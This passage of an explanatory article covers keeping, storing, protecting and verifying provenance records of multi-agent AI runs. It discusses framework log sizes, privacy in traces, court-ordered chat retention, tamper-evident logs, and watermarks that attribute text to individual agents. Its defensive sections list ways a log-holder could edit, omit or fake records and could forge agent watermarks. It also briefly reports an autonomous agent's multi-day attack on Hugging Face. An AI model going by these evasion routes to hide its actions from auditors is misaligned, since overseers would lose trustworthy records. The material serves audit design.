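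The agents' behaviour explains only part of the variation in record size. When the researchers replayed one scripted run through seven frameworks, so that every agent read and wrote nearly the same text, the largest record was still 6.7 times the size of the smallest.

Yu and colleagues also scored each record from 0 to 3 by whether someone could use it to reconstruct the conversation that the model received at a given step:

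- 0: The run left no files.
- 1: There are files, but they don't separate one model call from another.
- 2: The files separate the calls but lack a complete copy of what the tools returned.
- 3: At least one file or database holds a complete and exact history.

| Framework | Correct answers | Left on disk per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 3 |
| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 3 |
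| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 3 |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 3 |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 1 |
| SmolAgents | 100% | 0 | 0 |

To verify the top scores, the researchers placed a program between the agents and the model that recorded every request. They rebuilt all 194 recorded conversations from the frameworks' own files, with the text, tool inputs and order intact. They used the program's log to tell where each call began and ended, so the files alone may not be enough to determine this.

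CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK stored almost the same amount of data, but only the SDK's record is enough to reconstruct the conversation. LangGraph's record is 15 times as large as the SDK's and gets the same score. Some of the extra data has a use that the score doesn't measure. With only the newest checkpoint kept, LangGraph's record shrank to 0.31 MB and still scored 3, but a developer could no longer restore the run to an earlier step and replay it with a corrected figure.

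A score of 3 also doesn't make a run fully auditable, because even with a complete history, a reader has to infer where B's 14,000 came from. Most of the frameworks omit the agent's standing instructions from the record, because developers keep them in the program's code. A company that changes those instructions every week would need to save each version separately.

Records can be much larger in real use. Yu and colleagues examined a system that prepares supply-chain quotes and runs on InfiAgent, their own framework. One task left 131 MB of files, of which 2.6 MB was delivered work. The framework's logs and other files took up 79 MB, and the rest was input and reference material. That task was unusually large. The median for the eight tasks they audited was 715 KB.

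### Storing each piece of text once

Since most of the extra data consists of repeated text, software can remove it without losing information. Content-addressed storage keeps one copy of each distinct text and finds it by its hash. For the resale page in the van example, it works like this:

1. The software computes the page's hash, which typically takes up 32 bytes however long the page is.
2. It looks for that hash in the store. If the hash is new, the software saves the page under it. Otherwise it saves nothing.
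3. Wherever the page would appear in the log, the software writes the hash instead.
4. When someone opens the log, the software looks up each hash and puts the text back.

In the example of the 2 KB file, the store would contain one copy of the file. If each saved history is a list with one hash per round, the log contains 20,100 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 KB instead of 40 MB. The total size of the lists still grows with the square of the run's length.

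Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that does this for every text above 1 KB. On 70 runs from the seven frameworks that left records, it made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. All 310 files passed the checks after the program restored them, and every framework kept its score. Robert reports an average 20-fold reduction for Laminar's customers.

LangGraph's records shrank only to 0.50 MB because the method removes only exact copies, and LangGraph's snapshots often differ slightly. An ordinary compressed archive would take about 0.04 MB, but a developer would have to unpack all of it to read one message.

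The hash can also help a company find every answer that used the outdated resale page, because each of those runs has the same hash in its log. This search requires one store for all runs, whereas Laminar's software looks for repeats only within a single run. The search fails if the page shows a different advertisement on each visit, because each visit then produces a new hash, so the log should also include the page's address.

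### What cheaper records make impossible

A company can save more space by discarding information, and it then has to decide which later questions it can afford not to answer.

| What the company keeps | What remains possible | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of each step | Following the general course of the run | Checking a source's exact wording, or replaying a step with its original input |
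| Hashes without the text | Confirming that a copy found elsewhere is identical | Reading the text if nobody else kept it |
| A full record of 1% of runs | Estimating how often the price guide fails | Explaining a particular answer outside the sample, or finding every answer that a bad page affected |
| Full records for 30 days | Investigating recent answers | Investigating a mistake that comes to light later |

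In AgentFootprint's tests, a record with only a summary of each call scored 2. The summary of B's search might record that B found a resale value of 14,000 euros on a dealer's page. If the page gave that value for a van after three years, a reader couldn't see the mistake from the summary.

Sampling suits developers, who want to know how often something goes wrong. The van buyer wants to know about one answer, and with a 1% sample there is a 99% chance that the company has no record of it. The company could also keep the record of every run in which a tool failed, which would include the van buyer's run because the price guide failed to load. But that rule would miss a run in which the guide loaded and B ignored it.

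A record can expire before someone needs it, even when the retention period is long. The buyer plans to keep the van for five years and may not discover that the resale value was wrong until the end. Some laws set minimum retention periods, but many companies choose their own. Robert says some products keep traces for 7 days instead of 90 because the traces are so large, though Laminar profits from that argument.

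A company could instead delete parts of the record at different times. It might keep everything for three months, and after that only the answer, its claims and the text of the pages that support them. The buyer could still find the outdated page five years later. A developer could no longer learn that the price guide had failed, but would probably have little use for that information by then.

Storage companies charge less for files that customers rarely open, but they attach conditions. *Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for its storage service, lists minimum storage periods of 30 to 180 days for several cheaper classes, and fees for retrieving files. One of those classes bills every file as at least 128 KB, so a 2 KB message saved there on its own would be billed at 64 times its size.

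### The price of a run with 10,000 agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) described a run in which about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens.

OpenAI didn't publish the size of the record, so the table is based on three assumptions: a token takes up four bytes, the agents read ten times as much distinct text as they wrote, and a wasteful system saves everything 50 times. The monthly costs are calculated from the rate of $0.015 per gigabyte listed in Cloudflare's *Pricing*.

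| What the company stores | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents wrote, once | 0.52 TB | $8 |
| Everything they wrote and read, once | 5.7 TB | $86 |
| Everything they wrote and read, 50 times | 286 TB | $4,290 |

At the rate of $0.020 in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, each cost would be a third higher.

The model calls cost far more than storing the record. OpenAI used an internal model with no public price, but at the $50 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the agents' output alone would cost $6.5 million. Willison used the same price to estimate that the output of OpenAI's whole effort, which included other problems, cost $15 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Keeping the record for a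 year would cost about $51,000 with duplicates, or 0.8% of the $6.5 million, and about $1,000 without them.

A real bill gives a similar result with fewer assumptions. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that the programmer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days, using 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. At four bytes per token, saving every request in full would take 2.4 TB and cost $36 a month.

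Records from more typical products are also affordable to store. Yu and colleagues calculate that at 10,000 tasks a day, LangGraph's documented setup would produce 51 GB of records daily. A company that kept a full year of those records would pay about $280 a month at Cloudflare's rate.

These estimates leave out the fees for saving and opening files. Cloudflare charges $4.50 per million writes, so saving a 2 KB text as a separate file costs as much as keeping it for 12 years. A company that uses content-addressed storage should therefore pack many small texts into each file.

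### Delay, indexing, deletion and review

Recording can slow an agent down. LangGraph lets developers choose when it saves:

- Before each new step, which is the safest option but makes the agent wait.
- During the next step, which is faster but may lose a checkpoint if the program crashes.
- Only when the run ends, which is fastest but loses the intermediate steps in a crash, when a developer is most likely to need them.

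A model call usually takes seconds, and saving a snapshot usually takes a small fraction of a second, so most products can save snapshots during the run without slowing it much.

Searching the record costs more than storing it. Opening one run is easy if the company knows its identifier. To find every answer that used the resale page, the company needs either an index from pages to runs or software that searches all the records. Robert writes that Laminar designed its storage around opening one run at a time, partly because a shared dictionary of messages for a busy customer quickly becomes large. Laminar is working on such a dictionary anyway.

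Deleting a record takes work even though Cloudflare and AWS charge nothing for a delete request, because someone has to find all the copies first. AgentFootprint found that agents leave data in working folders, session databases, hidden folders and caches. Content-addressed storage leaves fewer copies, but two customers' runs may share one. The software must keep a shared copy, such as the resale page, until no remaining run points to it and then delete it, so it needs an accurate count of those pointers.

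Saving only the changes can leave deleted text on disk. In *DeltaChannel + RemoveMessage message compression*, a developer on LangChain's forum asks how to remove old messages from an agent's history under this method. The software can record the removal as one more change, but the earlier change still contains the message's text. This matters most when a company has to erase a person's data at their request. Yu and colleagues consider such obligations a greater concern than the price of disk space.

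Reviewing the record is the largest cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, one reading of the 130 billion tokens from OpenAI's run would cost about $1 million, while storing them for a year would cost less than $100. For an ordinary task with a 0.33 MB record, one reading would cost about 66 cents and a year's storage less than a hundredth of a cent. A cheaper model would reduce the cost of review, but models that read logs still often misidentify the step that caused a failure, so a developer may also need to replay the run.

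In practice, the main limit on provenance is the work of reviewing records, followed by the work of deleting them properly. A company that can't afford to review every run can review a sample and still keep all the full records in case a user questions a particular answer.

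## How can a record be kept without exposing private data and trade secrets?

A company that stores every run in full also stores everything its users typed and everything its agents read. A thief may steal those records, an employee may browse them, and a court may order the company to hand them over.

### What a full trace exposes

Wang and colleagues say that auditing agents without violating privacy is still an open problem. Suppose the van buyer runs a courier firm and uploaded its accounts so that the planner could judge what the firm can afford.

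| Item in the trace | Whom it exposes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | The user | A rival learns that the courier firm is short of money |
| Retrieved documents | People named in them | A private seller's phone number stays in the log after the seller removes the advertisement |
| Passwords and access keys in tool calls | The user or the company | A thief uses them to place orders |
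| System prompts (an agent's standing instructions) | The company that built the agent | A competitor copies them |
| Written reasoning and messages between agents | The companies that built the model and the agents | A competitor trains its own model to imitate them |

People named in retrieved documents have the least protection because they usually don't know the record exists. They may not appear in the answer. If searcher B looked up a seller and opened three pages about other people with the same name, the trace would contain all three pages.

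A trace of the agents' reasoning is valuable to competitors because, unlike the finished answer, it shows how the planner divided the task, which searches failed and what the agents tried next. With enough traces, a competitor could train a cheaper model to work the same way.

### What the graph reveals without its contents

Deleting the text and keeping only the graph can still expose private data. If an agent called a tool named "search_medical_records" and then one named "find_oncologist", anyone who sees the two names can guess what the user asked about.

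Common logging practice keeps tool names in the record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool an agent uses, and its description if available, but leaves out the tool's inputs and results unless a developer chooses to record them. It also recommends recording the number of tokens in each prompt. A jump of 60,000 tokens after a short question suggests that the user uploaded a long document. The conventions also require a conversation identifier when one is available, which links a user's later questions to earlier ones.

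A company could replace tool names with codes, but someone who knows the product might still recognise a tool by its position in the graph. The arrangement of steps can itself be a trade secret, since it shows how the company splits up a question.

### Why OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out by default

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions were that logging software should not capture system prompts, user messages or model outputs by default, but should let developers opt in. The stated reasons were that storing so much text can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and a company may want different people to have access to operational data and user data.

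Version 1.27.0 of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts as long as developers could turn capture off. A later version changed this rule.

Under the newer default, the record of the van run would show that one of B's page requests failed, but not which page B had requested. It would contain neither the resale page nor the figure of 14,000 euros. A developer could see that the purchase search had a problem but couldn't connect it to the answer. A company that wants usable provenance therefore has to opt in to recording such details.

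For products with real users, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then monitor speed and errors without access to what users wrote.

### Deleted chats in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

A company's deletion policy stops protecting users if a court overrides it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) report in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and that it covered even chats that users had marked for deletion.

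OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the two sides. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could therefore remain in OpenAI's storage long after the general duty ended.

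The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers accepted this as a start. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved their work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

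In a November letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that removing identifying details from so many records was technically complicated, and that handing them over early would increase the risk to privacy. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026. He wrote that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that restricted how the publishers could use the logs.

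OpenAI had already delivered the logs in December, but had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to start over and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026). OpenAI delivered a new version a week later. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

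The publishers then asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it continued deleting chats after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of trying to invade users' privacy (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes*, 2026). Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for their written arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in the copyright case (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

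The same could happen to the records of an agent product. They would probably expose more than ordinary chat logs, because they also contain the pages, files and tool results that the agents used.

### Module privacy

A company may be willing to show which data passed through a step but not how the step turns inputs into outputs. *Provenance Views for Module Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2010) studies this problem in scientific workflows and calls each step a module. Keeping a module's code secret isn't enough, because a reader who sees many of its inputs and outputs can work out what it does.

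One proposal is to hide some data items in every run. A module is Γ-private (gamma-private) if, for every input, at least Γ different outputs remain possible given what a reader of the record can see. This must hold even if the reader has unlimited computing power and sees the visible items from every run.

One of their examples is a module with two yes-or-no inputs and three yes-or-no outputs, here called X, Y and Z. X is yes if at least one input is yes, Y is yes if at least one input is no, and Z is yes if the inputs are the same. The reader doesn't know these rules.

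| Input 1 | Input 2 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

If the company hides Y and Z, the reader can still see that two "no" inputs make X "no", but Y and Z could each be "yes" or "no". That leaves four possible outputs, and the same is true for every other input, so Γ is 4.

If the company hides the two inputs instead, the reader sees all the outputs. Only three different combinations of X, Y and Z appear in the table, so Γ is 3. Both choices hide two columns, but hiding the outputs gives more protection. Hiding one input and one output can also work. For example, Γ is again 4 if the company hides Input 2 and Y.

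The company has to hide the same columns in every run. If it showed Y and Z even once for a given input, the reader could fill them in wherever that input appeared again.

Some items are more useful to readers than others, so Davidson and colleagues score each one by how much readers lose when it is hidden, then look for the set to hide with the lowest total score. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but they also give methods for finding approximate answers.

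### A proprietary agent

Suppose searcher B gets resale values from another firm's valuation agent. The agent takes a van's model, age and mileage, and returns one of 20 price bands and a demand rating from 1 to 5. The record of one run reveals a single valuation, but the records of 100,000 runs would let a competitor copy much of the firm's pricing.

If the firm hid only the demand rating, five outputs would remain possible for every van and Γ would be 5, but the competitor could still see every price band. Γ counts complete outputs, so the most valuable part of an output can be exposed even when Γ is high.

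Hiding the price band would protect it, but the buyer needs it to check the answer. Hiding the mileage may be a better compromise, because the buyer already knows it and a competitor would find it harder to tell which mileage led to which price. Neither measure would stop a competitor from paying to use the agent and asking it directly about thousands of vans.

The definition also fits language models poorly. It assumes that a module always gives the same output for the same input and has a limited number of possible outputs. An agent could write an enormous number of different paragraphs, so hiding the one it wrote gives a very high Γ even if a reader can easily guess what it said.

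Davidson and colleagues considered adding random noise to the data, as some statistical databases do, but rejected it because people use provenance to reproduce results and need the exact values. If a record of the van run showed a resale value of 13,700 instead of 14,000, an auditor checking the page would not find that number.

### When another step gives the secret away

Hiding an item may not help if a reader can calculate it from other items. Suppose the van company hides the purchase cost of 24,000 euros but shows the leasing cost of 25,200 and the calculator's difference of 1,200. Anyone who knows that the calculator subtracted one cost from the other can work out the hidden figure.

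Davidson and colleagues use the term "public module" for a workflow step whose behaviour everyone knows. If every module is secret, protecting each one separately is essentially enough, but public modules can undo that protection. One solution is to conceal what the public module does. *A Propagation Model for Provenance Views of Public/Private Workflows* (2012) describes another, which is to extend the hiding through the public modules to the data around them.

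In the van example, the final answer already gives the difference as 1,200 euros, so the company would have to hide the leasing cost. It would also have to hide the monthly price of 420 euros, because multiplying it by 60 gives the leasing cost. With these figures hidden, the user could check almost nothing.

### What each method costs an auditor

Companies have several other ways to limit what a reader sees.

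| Method | What it hides | What it costs an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, numbers or passages | Evidence may disappear along with private details |
| Grouping steps | Everything that passes between the steps in a group | The failed price guide disappears inside the purchase search |
| Role-based views | Items that the reader's role doesn't require | The auditor depends on whoever defines the roles |
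| Keeping hashes and deleting the text | The text, from everyone | The auditor can check a copy found elsewhere but can't read the original |
| Encryption with a key that the company can destroy | The text, from anyone without the key | The auditor can read everything before the company destroys the key and nothing afterwards |

Software can often find passwords and card numbers because they follow fixed patterns. It has more trouble with a phrase such as "the only courier in the village", which identifies someone without naming them. The National Law Review advises companies to treat removing identifying details as a way to reduce risk, not a guarantee, and notes that restricting access can matter as much. Redaction does less damage if the software replaces each name with its own code, such as "Person 1", and uses that code throughout, so an auditor can still follow one person through the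 record.

Grouping, which workflow researchers also used to make records easier to read, suits users better than auditors, because an auditor who suspects a fault inside a group needs to see what the group contains.

Role-based views can show each reader only the parts of the record that are useful to them. The buyer might see the three figures and their sources, a developer might see the tool calls with personal details removed, and an auditor might see the complete records of selected runs. But the full record still exists, so a thief could steal it or a court could demand it.

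A hash can reveal a short text. If the company deletes the resale value and keeps only its hash, anyone with the hash can compute the hashes of all whole numbers up to 50,000 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, but the company must keep that number secret from others while showing it to any auditor who wants to check a copy.

Encryption makes deletion easier, because destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. Copies that someone has already decrypted stay readable. Encryption also makes storage less efficient if the company encrypts the same resale page with a different key for each customer, because the encrypted copies no longer match and the software can't replace them with a single copy.

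### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

European data protection law gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions, but auditors want a log that nobody can change unnoticed.

A company can reduce this conflict by keeping personal text out of the permanent log. The log would contain a hash or a reference for each item, and the text would be encrypted and stored separately. When someone asks for erasure, the company would destroy the key and add a log entry with the date and the reason. An auditor could then see that an item had existed and when it became unreadable, but couldn't check whether it was evidence of a mistake.

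One run may contain data about several people. If a single key encrypts the whole van run and the private seller asks for erasure, destroying the key also removes the buyer's evidence about the resale value. Separate keys for each page and message would avoid this. The company would still have to find every place the seller's details appear, including any summary B wrote, and encryption doesn't help with that.

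Erasure can also harm the buyer who requests it, because they may still need the record when selling the van. The company could offer them a copy before deleting its own.

The agreement between OpenAI and the publishers settled a similar conflict by excluding logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement doesn't include a reason for this, but these places have similar data protection laws. A company can apply such an exception only if it knows where each request came from, so its records need to include at least the user's region.

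### Agents from several companies

Davidson and colleagues assume that one owner knows the whole workflow and decides what to hide. But if the van company rents searcher B from a search firm, and that firm rents the valuation agent from someone else, there may be no company that is allowed to see the whole workflow.

The firms can't make these decisions independently either. The 2012 paper shows that whether a step stays secret depends on how the steps connect, what the other steps do and which items are hidden. If the search firm promised to keep the purchase cost secret, the van company could still reveal it by publishing the leasing cost and the difference between the two.

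Each firm could instead keep a full record of its own part and share only the messages it exchanges, with agreed identifiers and hashes. To trace the 14,000, the van company would give the search firm the identifier of B's reply. The search firm would check its log and report that the price guide had failed to load. This protects everyone's secrets, but the firm that made the mistake has to investigate itself.

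An independent auditor could inspect all the records under a duty of secrecy and report only the cause. The Times case shows how difficult such inspections can be. OpenAI let the publishers examine its training data only on laptops it provided in one room in San Francisco. News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. Companies that share a chain of agents would do better to agree in advance on who provides the equipment, what software the auditor may install and who keeps a backup of the auditor's work.

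## Why should anyone outside the company believe the record?

Auditors can inspect only what a company gives them. The company usually holds the only copy of the record, and its staff can edit a log as easily as any other file. If the van buyer sued, the staff could delete the failed request to the price guide, or add a warning about the resale value that the buyer never saw.

Wang and colleagues searched published descriptions of logging and provenance systems, including PROV-AGENT, and found no protection against such changes, though some of these systems may have protection that nobody described. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as the company that holds it. Several well-established techniques can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that readers can detect later changes.

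### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here is part of the van log with invented, shortened hashes.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner sends brief to B | 0000 | 9c41 |
| 2 | Price guide fails to load | 9c41 | e07b |
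| 3 | B opens resale page | e07b | 52da |
| 4 | B reports 24,000 | 52da | b316 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Price guide loads", its hash is no longer e07b. Entry 3 still contains e07b, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch.

The company can avoid this by recomputing the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, which takes a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, perhaps 71fc. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, b316, would notice. An outsider can therefore detect changes to a log of any length by keeping one short code.

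Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source program that Zorz (2026) describes in *Halo-record*, builds such a chain. It adds a line for every tool call, model call, access to data and approval, and anyone can check the chain without the company's permission. Zorz warns that a company could still delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain. The company could also rebuild it after an edit, so a chain that the company holds itself does not prove that nobody altered or reordered the entries, although Zorz writes that it does.

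The remedy is a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by running a witness service. If the witness collects these values once an hour, the company has up to an hour to rewrite its newest entries.

A witness can't protect entries that the software never wrote. If the recorder skips failed requests, the chain will be intact but won't include the failed request for the price guide. If the recorder falsely writes "Price guide loads" from the start, the chain will preserve that entry.

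Halo-record can also import logs from other tools, such as OpenTelemetry and LangChain, but its chain can't reveal changes made before the import. Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the full inputs to tools. This protects privacy, but an auditor may need to get the original material elsewhere.

### Signatures, timestamps and attestation

To sign a record, a company uses a private key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that someone with the private key signed exactly that text. Signatures are most useful between firms whose interests conflict. If the search firm signs searcher B's reply, the van company can't change the 24,000 and blame B, and the search firm can't deny sending it. But a company that signs only its own log can rewrite the log and sign it again.

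An outside timestamping service receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both. This proves that the log existed by then, so a company can't invent one after a complaint and backdate it. However, the log may be older than its timestamp. A company could also timestamp two versions of a log and later produce the more convenient one.

Hardware attestation checks the software that makes the record. A chip in the server computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. An auditor compares this hash with the hash of a recorder whose code is public. If the company had changed the recorder to skip failed requests, the hashes would differ. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the check doesn't cover agents on other machines.

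| What the company does | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an old entry | A hash chain, if a witness holds a later hash |
| Invents a whole log after a complaint | An outside timestamp |
| Changes a figure that another firm sent | The other firm's signature |
| Runs a recorder that skips failed requests | Hardware attestation |
| Shows the buyer one log and a court another | A witness that stores a single chain |
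| Runs an extra agent with no recorder | Records held by someone else |
| Gives the recorder a fake web page | Records held by someone else |

For the last two, an auditor could compare the log with the bill from the company that hosts the model. If the bill lists 15 model calls and the log lists only 12, three are missing from the log. The website that publishes the price guide may also have logged B's failed request.

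### A proposed standard

In *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026), Birkholz and Heldt propose a common format for records of agents' sessions. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They want a record to match the conversation that took place, and to keep its value as evidence when it passes to a new holder. The format has entries for messages, tool calls and results, written reasoning, and system events such as the start of a session. A signature can cover the whole record. The draft relies on other IETF work for attestation and for making signed records auditable.

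The signature and most of the content are optional, so a record with only a version number and an identifier would conform to the format. The format is this flexible partly because Birkholz and Heldt based it on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents, one of which, Cursor, left out times, session identifiers and model names. Their conversion software creates an identifier for each Cursor session and enters the model as "unknown". A signature on the converted record would therefore also cover an identifier that Cursor never recorded. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encrypts some of its reasoning, so an outsider could verify that the text hadn't changed but couldn't read it.

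A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it matches what happened. To come closer to showing that, a company would need to add attestation, which the format doesn't require. The draft is an early proposal, and the February version was due to expire on August 23, 2026, unless a new one replaced it.

For now, companies adopt such tools mainly for commercial reasons. Kuan told Zorz that vendors volunteer because a log customers can check "closes deals", though most people using halo-record so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also said that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it.

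To show the need for better logs, Kuan cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, Hugging Face reported that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and that reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical. A hash chain would have shown whether anyone had altered the surviving logs, but it couldn't have restored the missing ones.

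### Text that has lost its log

People copy answers into emails and reports, and the log doesn't go with them. The per-agent watermark from *When Only the Final Text Survives*, called Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), still works on such text. The method has four steps:

1. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. IET shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. It then adjusts the scores slightly according to a fixed pattern, which also depends on the key, and reverses the shuffle. The agent becomes a little more likely to choose certain tokens, and the favoured tokens change with each preceding token.
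2. The auditor has a list of all the agents' keys. For each token in the text, software repeats the shuffle with each key and looks up the pattern's value where that token landed. With the writer's key, these values average above zero. With any other key, they average about zero.
3. The software averages the values over a sliding window of 64 tokens. If x(i, a) is the value of token i under agent a's key, the agent's score for the window that starts at token t is:

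   f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t + 1, a) + … + x(t + 63, a)] / 64

4. The software subtracts the second-highest agent's score from the highest to get a margin for each window. Change-point detection keeps a running total of how far the margins are above or below their average. The software marks a boundary where this total is furthest from zero, provided that it exceeds a set threshold, and then looks for further boundaries. Each segment goes to the agent with the strongest signal in it.

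Suppose searcher A wrote 200 tokens and searcher B wrote the next 200, and each scores 0.3 on its own text. In a window entirely within A's text, A scores 0.3 and B about 0, so the margin is 0.3. In a window with 32 tokens from each, both score 0.15 and the margin is 0. The drop shows that one agent took over from the other.

IET was about 82 to 87% accurate in tests on nine arrangements of agents, all running a small Llama model, with 484 examples each. Two existing watermarks, adapted so that each agent had its own key, were 74 to 84% accurate, which means much of the benefit comes from giving each agent a key. IET was much better at recovering which agents followed which. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored at least 0.91, compared with at most 0.62 for the other watermarks and 0.83 for the best method without a watermark.

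When the researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed runs, a model with IET kept 45 to 65% of its accuracy in identifying which agent was at fault. The watermark caused no significant loss of accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, although samples this small could fail to reveal a modest loss.

Ordinary editing weakens the signal only slightly. Cutting a quarter of the text reduced the share of correctly attributed tokens by less than 1%. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced it by about 5%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced it by almost 6%. In these tests, the software was given the start and end of each agent's text, so the losses could be larger in practice. Short contributions are also a problem, because a sentence such as "Buying saves 1,200 euros" is much shorter than the 64-token window.

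IET assumes that the agents are honest and that each generates its text with its own key. The researchers didn't test it against attempts to remove or forge the watermark. A company could turn off the watermark for one agent, or run searcher B with the planner's key, making the planner appear responsible. The auditor also needs a correct list of keys, and if the company supplies it, outsiders again have to trust the company.

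The tests joined the agents' messages in order, which kept each agent's original words. In the van example, a writing agent merges the findings and chooses every token with its own key, so an auditor would find mainly the writer's signal. B's signal could survive where the writer copied a long passage word for word, but not where it paraphrased B's finding.

Chang and Echizen designed their watermark for agents that overwrite one another's text. At each step, the software reads the list of earlier agents from the previous text, adds the current agent, and embeds the new list in the next text. The list in the final text can therefore include agents whose words have disappeared. If the software misreads the list, the error can carry over to later steps. A stronger watermark nearly eliminated such errors in the researchers' tests but made the text less natural. The method also assumes that agents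 work one after another, so it would need changes to represent two searchers working in parallel.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Software called Lean checked every step of the proof, so outsiders can verify it without any record of the run. But there is a dispute about where the ideas came from, and it shows which facts a trustworthy record could settle.

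Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using a smooth outside force to attack the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster says that they obtained a blowup on August 15 and that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. He says almost nobody else was using the approach. The pair had also put drafts of their work into Codex, and Buckmaster says OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions. But he accuses no one and says, "I do not know whether our data was used."

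OpenAI says it began work on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the versions that its solution later settled. About 100 agents then solved the version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. OpenAI gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and used Codex to combine the best ideas from different groups. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

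Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof. As Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. The similarity may have an innocent explanation, since according to Quanta Magazine both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy.

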